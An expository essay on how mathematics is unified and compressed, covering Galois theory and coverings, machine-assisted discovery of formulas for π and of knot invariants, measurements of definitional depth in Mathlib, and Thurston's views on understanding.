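In algebra, a "field" is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. The remainders 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, form a field that sits inside a larger one with 64 members. Squaring is a symmetry of the larger field. It preserves multiplication, and it preserves addition because (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and 2ab is 0. Squaring six times returns every member to itself, so the symmetries form a cycle of six. Galois theory matches each subgroup of these symmetries with the subfield, or field inside the larger one, whose members it leaves fixed.

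Topology has a very similar theorem. A covering of a space is another space laid over it so that each small enough patch has separate copies above it. If a circle winds six times around another circle, every point below has six points above. Turning the upper circle by a sixth of its length is a symmetry of the covering, and repeating this turn also gives a cycle of six symmetries. Each subgroup gives a covering between the two circles, formed by treating points on the upper circle as the same when a turn in the subgroup carries one to the other.

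| Size of subgroup | Number system it fixes | Covering it gives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 members | the lower circle itself |
| 3 | 4 members | winds twice |
| 2 | 8 members | winds three times |
| 1 | 64 members | winds six times |

In both columns a larger subgroup gives a smaller object, and the list is complete. The cycle of six has only four subgroups, so no number system with 16 or 32 members lies inside the one with 64, and no covering that winds four or five times lies below the one that winds six.

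The common form lets mathematicians do algebra by drawing loops. For example, the equation y³ − 3y = t, with t as a variable, has three different solutions for each complex value of t except 2 and −2. Together, these solutions form a covering of the plane with those two points removed. When t is between −2 and 2, all three solutions are real. Moving t from there once around 2 and back swaps the lowest and middle solutions, and moving it once around −2 and back swaps the middle and highest. These two swaps generate all six rearrangements of the solutions, so the equation's Galois group contains all six.

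The same method proves that every finite group is the Galois group of some equation with a variable t in its coefficients. Once enough points are removed from the plane, it has a covering with any chosen finite group as its symmetries. A result that goes back to Bernhard Riemann guarantees that such a covering comes from a polynomial equation. For equations with ordinary whole-number coefficients, there is no plane to draw loops in, and the corresponding question is far harder.

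Around 1960, Grothendieck defined "fundamental group" in a way that applies to both number systems and spaces. With this definition, the two correspondences, which had been seen as analogous, became cases of one theorem.

### Counting patterns of argument

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a general account of unification in 1981, in which a theory explains by deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of an argument with blanks, instructions for filling them, and an account of which lines follow from which. One such pattern is roughly "Find the symmetries of the large object over the small one, then list the subgroups to find everything in between." The blanks can be filled with either number systems or coverings, so one pattern replaces two.

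People can count patterns in ways that make unification too easy. Any two patterns become one if we join them with "or", and we can derive every truth with the single pattern "P, therefore P". Kitcher saw this problem and required patterns to be stringent, meaning that the filling instructions must rule a lot out. This excludes "P, therefore P", which accepts anything. But he gave no general rule for trading stringency against the number of patterns, so neither a person nor a program could use his account to calculate a score.

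A more practical test is whether the common form lets someone prove a result in one field by working in the other, or prove results that no one could prove before. Galois theory and coverings clearly pass this test. Jamie Tappenden's "theory" of milkshakes and Saturn fails, because nothing about milkshakes follows from facts about Saturn.

### Formulas for pi

The Ramanujan Machine group at the Technion in Haifa has made the most direct attempt to unify mathematics by machine. It writes programs that search for formulas for constants such as π. Many of these formulas are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. Cutting off a continued fraction after n steps gives an ordinary fraction that approximates the constant.

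Elimelech, David and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants*, describe how they found their main concept, which they called a conservative matrix field. They noticed in earlier formulas that the numerators and denominators of the approximating fractions shared enormous factors whenever the limit was a well-known constant. A program can test for such factors without knowing the limit in advance. The group ran the test on more than 5,000 computers, most of them lent by volunteers, and found hundreds of new formulas. These fell into families, and the researchers arrived at the concept by studying how the members of a family were related.

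Their leading example concerns ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is about 1.20206. Picture a grid of points (x, y). Formulas in x and y assign a matrix, here a two-by-two table of numbers, to each step right and each step up, and a path through the grid gives the product of its matrices. The field is "conservative" because all paths between the same two points give the same product. Take the journey from (1, 1) to (2, 2), with each matrix written as its two rows:

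- Right then up: (0, −1), (1, 9) times (−3, −64), (1, 21).
- Up then right: (0, −1), (1, 6) times (0, −1), (1, 21).

Both products have rows (−1, −21) and (6, 125). The right-hand column gives the ratio −21/125. Adding 1 gives 104/125, and the reciprocal, 125/104 or about 1.2019, is an estimate of ζ(3). Two steps to the right give only 251/216, or about 1.162, which is 1 + 1/8 + 1/27. Every direction converges to the same constant, but some converge much faster. The diagonal reproduces the approximations Roger Apéry used in 1978 to prove that ζ(3) is irrational.

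Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (*From Euler to AI*, 2025) then asked how many published formulas for π fit into one such field. They started from the source files of 455,050 papers, which contained about 278 million mathematical expressions, including 121,662 equations with the symbol π. Most of these equations were unrelated to calculating π. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut the list to 3,367, and GPT-4o picked out 1,656 series and continued fractions. GPT-4o also translated formulas into code and made up to three attempts to repair code that failed to run. A numerical check on 660 candidates confirmed 385 as formulas for π.

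The rest of the work used ordinary algebra programs. The group rewrote each formula as the simplest rule that computes each term from earlier ones, which reduced the 385 formulas to 153 distinct rules. They then compared how fast the rules converged and how accurate their fractions were for the size of the denominators. When two rules looked related, an algorithm the group had designed searched for an exact transformation between them, and finding one proved the rules equivalent. For example, the algorithm proved that a series Srinivasa Ramanujan published in 1914 is equivalent to one from a 2020 paper.

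Raz and colleagues used this method to unify 166 of the 385 formulas (43%) under a single three-dimensional matrix field, including formulas by Lord Brouncker, Euler and Gauss from three different centuries. The paper also reports that 94% of the formulas have a proven relation to at least one other formula, but this is a much weaker kind of unification. The 43% figure covers only formulas the pipeline managed to extract, mostly series and continued fractions with simple rules, so it may not hold for other kinds of formulas.

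Here, people came up with the unifying definition, which they saw in formulas the search program had found. Two years later, the language models did more clerical work than anyone would have done by hand. The definition also had precedents. Elimelech and colleagues connect it with "Wilf–Zeilberger pairs", an established tool for proving identities, and the group later credited early instances to Bill Gosper.

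Kitcher's worry about unification that comes too easily partly applies here. The group later found that all solutions of linear differential equations with polynomial coefficients, a huge class of functions, have matrix fields, so it means little that a formula belongs to one. That 166 formulas share the same field means much more, because its three matrices are fixed and each match needs an exact transformation.

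There is also evidence that the definition helps people prove new results. In *New Directions in Irrationality*, Leibtag, Barkan and colleagues (2026) show that the classical constructions people have tried since Apéry are all directions in matrix fields. By trying other directions, they improved the known limits on how closely fractions can approximate ζ(2) and ζ(3). Without using a language model, they also proved that Aζ(3) + Bζ(4) is irrational for all rational A and B that are not both zero. While they were writing, the mathematician Lai posted a proof of the same irrationality result, which a language model had generated by a different method. So the theorem did not require matrix fields, although the matrix-field proof also gives an explicit sequence of fractions and a numerical bound for every such combination.

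The matrix field has organised and extended the older work, but it has not replaced other methods. Leibtag and colleagues list a proof that ζ(5) is irrational and OpenAI's proof that Catalan's constant is irrational, both of which came from techniques based on determinants instead. Matrix fields also produce formulas faster than people can prove them. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), the group set 8 questions and 2 conjectures as a public contest in July, with most of the formulas coming from matrix fields. When the contest opened, the leading language models could solve none of these problems in a single attempt, but entrants later solved some.

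### Knots

The company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney used neural networks to look for links between fields. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reports two results, the better known of which concerns knots, which are closed loops in space. Topologists compute a whole number called the signature from a surface whose edge is the knot. The space around most knots also has a natural curved geometry, with a volume and other measurements. Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

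The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, broke the knot work into eleven steps. The mathematicians chose about a dozen geometric measurements and assembled data on 2.7 million knots. A network learned to predict the signature with 78% accuracy, and an analysis showed that its predictions depended almost entirely on three of the inputs. These were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ, and a second number, λ. μ describes the short way around a thin tube that encloses the knot, and λ describes the long way.

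The mathematicians then combined the three inputs into a quantity they called the natural slope, the real part of λ/μ. If you leave the short loop at a right angle and walk straight ahead on the tube until you meet it again, you have gone once around the long way, minus some multiple of the short way. The slope is that multiple. It is about twice the signature, and on its own it predicted the signature as well as all the inputs together. The mathematicians found counterexamples to their first conjecture about the size of the error, then proved a corrected version that limits the error in terms of the volume and one further measurement.

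So people supplied the definition, guided by a pattern the network found. Google DeepMind's announcement (2021) likewise says that the topologist Marc Lackenby discovered the slope with guidance from the analysis of the network. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the network "effectively conjectured" the relation. That is too generous, because the network's output was a list of important inputs, not the formula that joins them. Davis goes further and argues that conventional statistics would probably have found the three inputs too. This seems right for a problem with a dozen inputs and millions of examples, though nobody had done it.

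The other 2021 result is a better case for neural networks. It concerns the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which come from pairs of rearrangements and are important in the study of symmetry. Each pair also has a diagram of the rearrangements between its two members, and a conjecture from the 1980s holds that the unlabelled diagram determines the polynomial. These diagrams can have hundreds of thousands of points, too many for anyone to develop an intuition for them. The team analysed a network trained on the diagrams and unexpectedly found that swaps involving the first or last position mattered unusually often. This led them to define a "hypercube decomposition", a way of splitting each diagram into two parts from which they could calculate the polynomial.

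Again people wrote the definition, but here the machine's hint was hard to replace. Mathematicians have kept using the idea. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, studied the team's proposed formula for one family of diagrams, and *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) calls the approach "very promising". In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of manuscripts written by an internal model, including a claimed proof of the 1980s conjecture. Caselli and Marietti had been developing a method aimed at the same conjecture, and they published it anyway in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) because they considered it interesting in its own right.

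### Murmurations

In 2022, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov found another surprise in elliptic curves. They had been using machine learning to predict properties such as rank, which measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. The programs made these predictions from the numbers a_p, the same counts that appear in Langlands's match. To see what the programs were detecting, the researchers sorted curves by rank and averaged a_p over many curves of similar complexity. Plotted against p, the averages rose and fell in waves. They called the waves murmurations, after the movements of flocking starlings.

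The pattern doesn't appear in a single curve, which may be why nobody had noticed it. Martin describes the later work in *Variations on murmurations* (2025). Andrew Sutherland ran large computations that made the pattern clearer, and he found it in other families of objects. In *Murmurations* (2023), Nina Zubrilina proved that it exists for a broad class of modular forms, the symmetric functions that Langlands's programme matches with elliptic curves. Others found it in several more families, and papers such as *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) were still appearing this autumn.

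The machine contributed even less here. Its success at prediction gave people a reason to look, and they found the waves by taking averages. No one needed a new unifying definition either, because the Langlands programme had already related most of these families to one another. The murmurations were a new fact about objects that mathematicians already knew how to compare.

He thinks machine learning unifies mathematics in a different way. In *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, an interview with Manon Bischoff, he says that specialists in neighbouring areas often can't follow one another, but find common ground once they talk about data and patterns. That is a real benefit, but the specialists share a method of investigation. A number theorist and a geometer who both train networks still have no theorem that applies to both their subjects.

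He also co-wrote *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a comment published in *Nature* on 11 June 2026, which judged that no AI system had yet invented a radically new concept (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026). The cases above are consistent with that judgement, but they all used older and weaker systems than those of late 2026. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, draws on many fields, but using several fields in one proof does not by itself give them common definitions.

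### One formal scheme for known theories

Some areas of mathematics already fit together without any new ideas. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2026) arranges 65 basic theories in a single diagram and defines 88 structures that they describe. The diagram's six main branches deal with comparing, combining, deducing, counting, collecting into sets, and taking limits. Tegmark defines the structures in a programming language with only nine commands, in which the program for subtracting one natural number from another is eight letters long. Lean has checked the definitions and the main theorems.

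The diagram has several kinds of link. A theory can specialise another by adding axioms. For example, commutative groups are groups in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter, so everything true of all groups is true of them. A theory can also add new symbols with definitions, which shortens statements without making anything new provable about the old symbols. Or it can build its objects from another theory's objects, as people build fractions from pairs of whole numbers.

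Tegmark counts two theories as the same if each proves the other's axioms after translation. This matters for Kitcher's problem. The logic of "not" and "or" is usually given four axioms, but Jean Nicod found a single axiom that can replace them. If fewer axioms meant more unification, Nicod would have unified logic further, yet by Tegmark's standard his version and the four-axiom version are the same theory.

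So a great deal of known mathematics fits one formal scheme, but that had been clear since the early 20th century, when mathematicians learned to express nearly everything in terms of sets. A common language is the least demanding kind of unification. None of the three kinds of link would capture the fact that subgroups classify number systems in the same way as they classify coverings. This is a similarity in how two theories behave, and neither theory comes from the other by adding axioms, adding symbols or building new objects.

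Tegmark writes that he organised the tree without AI, starting in 1996, and used AI tools for plots, proofreading and some of the Lean proofs. He asks whether AI could now extend it automatically. A program could keep adding boxes forever, since adding an axiom to a theory makes a new one, but it would need a way to tell which theories are worth studying.

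## How much do layers of definitions shorten mathematics?

A definition shortens mathematics without making anything new true. "Prime", for example, is short for "greater than 1, and not the product of two smaller whole numbers". A proof that uses the word remains valid if the longer phrase replaces it each time. "Greater" and "smaller" have definitions too, and one can expand those in the same way until only primitive symbols remain. Logicians therefore call definitions eliminable. How much length they save depends mostly on how they build on one another.

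### How nesting multiplies the saving

Let D1 stand for the two letters aa, D2 for D1D1, D3 for D2D2, and so on up to D10. Each definition is two symbols long, so D10 has a wrapped length (its length as written) of 2. Its unwrapped length, after we expand every definition, is 2^10, or 1,024. Its definitional depth, the number of layers, is 10. With twenty layers, the unwrapped length would be 1,048,576.

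Layers of definitions can greatly shorten a text only if each layer is used more than once and the text has repeated parts. If each definition used the previous one once and added a single letter, ten layers would expand to only 11 letters. A random string of 1,024 letters contains few long repeats, so definitions would barely shorten it.

### Lemmas and stronger axioms

A lemma is a theorem that people prove in order to use it in another proof. In 1935, Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can remove every lemma from a proof in standard logic. Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that removing a lemma means copying its proof into each place that uses it. A lemma therefore shortens a proof only if it is used more than once, and it can shorten the proof a great deal if it is used many times, especially if its own proof uses other lemmas.

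Suppose someone is standing on stair 0 and can always climb from one stair to the next. We want to prove that they can reach stair 1,024. A proof without lemmas has to apply the climbing rule to each stair separately. If it left one out, the same proof would also work for a staircase with that step missing.

Lemmas make this much shorter. We call k a stride if a person on any stair can get k stairs higher. We know that 1 is a stride. If k is a stride, then so is 2k, because the person can climb k stairs twice. Applying this lemma ten times, starting from k = 1, shows that 1,024 is a stride.

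So far the saving is the same as with ten layers of definitions, but we can also prove lemmas about strides. Call j a boost if multiplying any stride by 2^j gives another stride. The doubling lemma shows that 1 is a boost. If j is a boost, so is 2j, because multiplying by 2^j twice is the same as multiplying by 2^(2j). Doubling 1 five times gives 32, so 32 is a boost and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is a stride. With one more concept of this kind, we can reach stair 2^(2^32), and the proof grows by only a few lines if we take routine facts about powers for granted.

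The logicians Statman and Orevkov proved, in work published between 1979 and 1982, that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed stack of exponentials. Growth this fast requires statements about all objects of some kind. In logic that has only "and", "or", "not" and "if", removing lemmas can still make proofs exponentially longer, according to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) shows that different rules for handling "for every" and "there is" can also shorten lemma-free proofs by more than any fixed stack of exponentials.

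In 1984, George Boolos presented an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas. Without lemmas, Aryal recounts, the proof would be too long to write down in the physical universe. Programs can sometimes find the missing lemmas. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes a family of theorems whose lemma-free proofs need more than 2^n steps. Given the shortest lemma-free proofs, its algorithm adds lemmas to produce proofs whose length grows only in proportion to n.

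Stronger axioms can shorten proofs too. Unlike a definition or a lemma, a new axiom can make new statements provable, so we can't always rewrite proofs without it. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a new axiom can also drastically shorten proofs of statements that were already provable. One such statement is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for whole numbers and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

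The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could confirm this by checking the proof, so the axioms would contradict each other. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols. If we add an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument from consistency becomes a short proof.

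Harvey Friedman later found less artificial examples. One is a statement about tree-shaped networks. The length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, but the statement has a short proof from axioms that also cover sets of numbers.

Ordinary proofs are rarely like this. Aryal examined 143,448 proofs in Mathlib and found that only 17% contained an intermediate claim with its own proof. Of those claims, 74% were used once, so they helped to organise the proof but didn't shorten it. Naming every repeated part would halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. A few extreme proofs, with hundreds of nested claims, would become 2^300 to 2^450 times longer without those claims.

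These figures cover claims inside a single proof. Most reuse in Mathlib happens when one theorem or definition refers to another, and a different group has measured how much length that saves.

### A model with tallies and strings

*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that people discover and value the parts of mathematics that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress. It starts with a simple model in which a piece of mathematics is a combination of primitive symbols, and a definition or theorem is a macro, a short name for a longer combination. These combinations form a monoid, which is like a group except that its members don't need inverses.

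They compare two kinds of monoid. In the free abelian monoid, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so members differ only in how many of each symbol they contain. With one symbol, the members are tallies, or whole numbers. In the free monoid, order does matter, and the members are strings of symbols.

The expansion function f(s) measures how useful a set of macros is. It is the largest r such that every member of unwrapped length r or less can be written with at most s symbols, counting each macro as one symbol. Without macros, f(s) = s.

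Theorem 1 deals with place notation, in which numbers are written with tally strokes and macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Writing 352 takes three hundreds, five tens and two strokes, or 10 symbols, which is the sum of its digits. Every number up to 1,998 can be written with at most 27 symbols, but 1,999 needs 28, so f(27) = 1,998. Similarly, f(36) = 19,998. Every nine extra symbols multiply this limit by about ten, so it grows exponentially. The notation needs few macros, only six for numbers up to a million.

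In Theorem 3, the macros are all the squares, all the cubes, or all the powers of some other fixed degree. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. For example, 1,999 = 43² + 11² + 5² + 2². So four symbols are enough for any number, however large, and f(4) is infinite. For cubes and higher powers, the number of symbols needed also has a fixed limit, but it is higher than four.

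Theorem 3 makes the saving look better than it is, because the model counts each macro as one symbol however many there are. Someone who uses a thousand squares as macros has to remember a thousand names and pick the right one each time. Aksenov and colleagues prefer the powers of ten partly because people can remember only so many concepts. A different trade-off might suit a machine.

Theorem 4 is about strings made from at least two kinds of letter. If the number of macros of each length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, then f(s) is less than d × s for some constant d, because there are too many strings to give each one a short spelling. Two kinds of letter make about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 letters, but would make only 101 if order didn't matter. With 1,000 macros and the two letters themselves, ten symbols can spell only about 1.02 × 10^30 strings, so some 100-letter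 strings need at least eleven symbols. With a million macros, some still need at least six.

| What the macros shorten | Macros | Number of macros up to length 1,000,000 | Reach of s symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallies | powers of 10 | 6 | grows about tenfold for every 9 extra symbols |
| Tallies | squares above 1 | 999 | unlimited once s is 4 |
| Strings of two letters | one for each length from 2 up | 999,999 | less than 9 × s |

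The 9 in the last row comes from putting these values into the formula in Theorem 4. The reach for strings can grow faster than linearly in s, but only if the number of macros grows exponentially with their length.

### What the Mathlib measurements found

Aksenov and colleagues measured Mathlib as it stood in October 2025. They built a graph of about 464,000 entries, including definitions, lemmas and theorems, and counted how often each entry refers to the others. They treated the basic items in Lean's core as primitives with length 1. Every other entry's unwrapped length is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of the entries it refers to, counting repeats. For example, an entry that refers three times to something with unwrapped length 10 and twice to something with unwrapped length 50 has an unwrapped length of 130. The count covers both statements and proofs. For wrapped length, they counted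 tokens, the separate names and symbols in the Lean source.

The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 primitive terms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The deepest entries have about 300 layers below them.

Deeper entries are not noticeably longer as written, with a median wrapped length between about 50 and 120 tokens at nearly every depth. But their median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, as in the D1 to D10 example. Doubling 300 times gives a factor of about 2 × 10^90, so the extreme case is not very surprising.

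Powers of ten behave similarly. The macro for 10^j is always ten copies of the macro for 10^(j-1), although it stands for 10^j strokes. The wrapped length of these macros is therefore constant and can't predict their unwrapped length. Mathlib fits this pattern less well, because each extra token of wrapped length goes with about 0.4 extra bits of unwrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues explain this by treating Mathlib as a mixture of macros and ordinary members of the monoid, for which the model predicts such a relationship.

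### Is human mathematics a thin part of the whole?

Aksenov and colleagues infer from this match that human mathematics is a small part of all valid deduction. They think the number of human results grows as a fixed power of their length, while the number of all valid results grows exponentially with length.

Most valid deductions are almost certainly of no interest. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. If you start with ten true statements, join every pair with "and", and keep doing the same with the results, the count goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, ignoring small factors.

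Much of the rest probably can't be compressed either. Suppose a formula combines 100 true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the claim is that no choice of values makes it true. Aksenov and colleagues note that the shortest proof for a typical formula of this kind is believed to be exponentially long, because it has to cover essentially every combination. If so, no choice of definitions would make the proof short.

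The more specific claim, that human mathematics behaves like tallies rather than strings, is harder to support. The D1 to D10 example is a string, and ten macros reduce it from 1,024 letters to a single symbol. Theorem 4 limits what macros can do for every string at once, but mathematicians don't try to shorten every string. They could be working with strings and choosing the ones that repeat. The Mathlib data rule out macros scattered at random among strings, but nobody would expect mathematicians to choose definitions that way. Any large body of code that people build in layers would probably show similar exponential growth.

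The choice of macros is also an assumption. Aksenov and colleagues specify the macros in their model, and in Mathlib they count every entry that is not a primitive as a macro, including trivial special cases. They say they don't take this to be the true set. When they kept only definition-like entries, such as those for a new type of object or a property, the macros gave little compression. So most of the saving they measured seems to come from the whole network of definitions, lemmas and proofs, rather than from these definitions alone. They call finding the right macro set a deep open problem.

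Some of the layers come from Lean. When someone writes a + 0 = a, Lean inserts references to general definitions of addition and of numerals. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that 74.2% of the references between entries are automatic ones like these. Their graph has only 84 layers, though they built it by a different method and from a version of Mathlib four months newer. The figure of 300 layers therefore depends partly on Lean and on how the layers are counted.

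Mathlib's contributors also value reuse, and reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them. Aryal's comparison with other Lean code helps show how much this matters. For each proof, Aryal removed the intermediate claims and calculated how much one could save by naming the repeated parts. The figures below show how much of that saving the original proofs achieved, first for all proofs and then for those that don't call automated tools.

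| Source of the proofs | All proofs | Without automated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| Sample of OpenAI's AI-written library | 31% | 55% |

The research projects came close to Mathlib when automated tools were excluded, so people seem to reuse their work even when no reviewer is polishing it for a shared library. This supports the view that compression is typical of human mathematics. The OpenAI figures suggest that it is not typical of all correct mathematics, even on subjects that people care about. However, the human research sample covered only two efforts, and Aryal's method finds only exact repeats within one proof. It can't detect the reuse of a general lemma, such as the stride lemma, across different cases.

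### Compression as a guide to interest

If people value compressible mathematics, a program could use compression to decide what to work on. Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores. T0, for "taste", is an entry's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length, so it is high when definitions shorten the entry a lot. I0, for "interest", is the written length of a proof divided by the written length of its statement. A short statement with a long proof, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, should have a high I0.

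They also show how I0 can go wrong. One example is the theorem that a system of axioms has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement can be short even when k is enormous, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, but Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must be at least roughly √k symbols long. This gives endlessly many theorems with huge scores, and hardly anyone would care about most of them.

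As a remedy, Aksenov and colleagues propose a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An imaginary reader follows references from entry to entry and occasionally jumps to a random one, with a preference for entries that compress well. Entries where the reader spends more time get higher scores. This rewards results that support other valuable results, but counting references can also favor trivial facts. Li and colleagues found that the second most cited entry in Mathlib was the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem was not in the top 100. The preference for compression might correct this, but Aksenov and colleagues did not test the ranking.

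*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested similar measures against mathematicians' choices. Many Mathlib files list their main results, so a good measure should rank those results above other theorems in the same subfield. When a main result was paired with another theorem, guessing would pick the main result 50% of the time. The depth of a theorem's dependencies picked it 72.5% of the time, and the ratio of proof length to statement length 68.5%. Combining all the features available as soon as a theorem is proved raised this to 78.3%. Compression therefore only partly matches what mathematicians value.

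The results for definitions, which matter more for theory-building, are much weaker. The same kinds of features ranked main definitions above others in only 60.9% of pairs. Ranking definitions by how much later work used them did better, at 67.7%, but a definition's form did not help predict that use. Gangloff also generated close variants of known theorems, such as special cases and generalisations. With clues from the surrounding text removed, in 33% of cases the method picked the version mathematicians had kept, compared with 21% for guessing, and this small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant. A theory-builder has to make this sort of choice, for example when deciding whether to require inverses in a group.

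### Shorter is not the same as fruitful

Asvin G. agrees that a concept is useful if it compresses, but he objects to judging its worth by compression. He is criticizing the use of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Aksenov and colleagues use a narrower measure, since they only allow names for repeated pieces. A short program can produce the digits of π, for instance, but the digits have no known repeated pattern to name. The objection still applies to both measures, because both are based on the length a concept saves and not on the questions it lets people ask.

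Place notation is also one of his examples. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its decimal digits is. The digits of 1,998 add up to 27, so 1,998 is divisible by 3. This works because 10, 100 and every higher power of ten leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. Someone playing with decimal numerals could notice the pattern without looking for it, but Roman numerals have no digits to add. Theorem 1 measures how much shorter place notation makes numerals, but not how much easier it makes finding patterns in them.

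He illustrates the objection with the Riemann zeta function. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed from tables that roughly one in every log X numbers near a large number X is prime (using natural logarithms). The zeta function let mathematicians turn questions about the distribution of primes into questions about where the function equals zero. They could also ask what values it takes elsewhere on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places those zeros, which is an obvious question about a function but a very convoluted one to state in terms of primes.

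Aksenov and colleagues could reply that fruitful definitions also save length. If a definition opens new questions, people will use it in many later theorems, each of which will be shorter as a result. Gangloff's finding that later use is the better guide to a definition's importance fits this reply. But the saving appears only after people have written those theorems, so judging a definition by compression involves the same delay as judging it by fruitfulness in Tappenden's sense.

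## What would count as a theory that people understand?

A person can learn every definition in a theory and check every proof without understanding the theory. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), compared this to people printing out the first 10,000 primes when they first get a computer. They find they have no use for the list, because they wanted understanding rather than a collection of answers. He thought mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work helps other people think more clearly about mathematics. On that view, the text of a theory is only a means to people's understanding.

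### One idea, many ways to grasp it

Thurston's main example is the derivative, which describes how fast a function changes, and he lists seven ways to think about it. For the function x² at x = 3, if the input grows from 3 to 3 + h, the output grows by 6h + h², so the ratio of the two changes is 6 + h, which approaches 6 as h shrinks. The rule students memorise, that x² has derivative 2x, gives 6 directly. On a graph, 6 is the slope of the line that touches the curve at that point. If x is a time in seconds and x² a distance in metres, 6 is a speed in metres per second. The best straight-line estimate of (3 + h)² is 9 + 6h. For h = 0.01 it gives 9.06, while the true value is 9.0601.

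These versions give the same number, but someone who knows several of them can do more than someone who knows only one. The speed version leads naturally to acceleration. The estimate version still works for functions with many inputs and outputs, where no single slope exists. Thurston remembered spending a lot of time on each version and on reconciling it with the others. He said the differences tend to disappear when people turn the ideas into formal definitions, so a formal text can be complete and still omit much of what a mathematician knows.

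The formal definition of the derivative in Thurston's list also mistakenly ends with δ instead of ε. As written, it would let the function |x| have derivative 0 at its corner. Readers who already understand derivatives will probably correct the mistake without noticing it. This fits Thurston's view that people are not very good at checking formal correctness but are quite good at sensing where an argument might be weak.

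Understanding also depends on the audience. Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, using gestures and drawings. He put the same proof at an hour as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper. When he presented one of his own theorems at a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for the analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts.

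Thurston's career allows a comparison between two ways of sharing mathematics. He first worked on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He quickly proved several major theorems, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought good questions remained. He blamed the loss of interest on papers that relied on background few readers shared, and on his own belief that people only wanted to know the answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional manifolds, he sent course notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reproduces a later remark in which he was pleased that many people had proved theorems he had once tried and failed to prove. The comparison is loose, since the subjects differed and he was better known by then. But in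 foliations, publishing correct theorems seems to have left fewer people who understood the field.

Not everyone accepts Thurston as a guide. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about generalising from himself. *As Thurston Says* criticises drawing general conclusions about mathematics from quotations by famous mathematicians, because empirical work shows that mathematicians' opinions are diverse and unstable.

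Experts believed Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Thurston took this as a sign of how mathematics normally works, but the example also shows the risk of relying on the main ideas. The experts were right about them, but the proof turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to fix.

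### Proofs that nobody can survey

By the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions that share a border have different colours. Suppose some map needs five, and that we pick one with as few regions as possible. If one of its regions has only three neighbours, we can merge it into one of them. The new map has fewer regions, so it needs only four colours. When we put the region back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which is a contradiction.

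If a region has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. To free a colour, we start from the red neighbour and collect every region we can reach by crossing only red and green regions. If the collection doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it frees red. If it does, it forms a ring with the original region that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow inside the ring then frees one of those colours.

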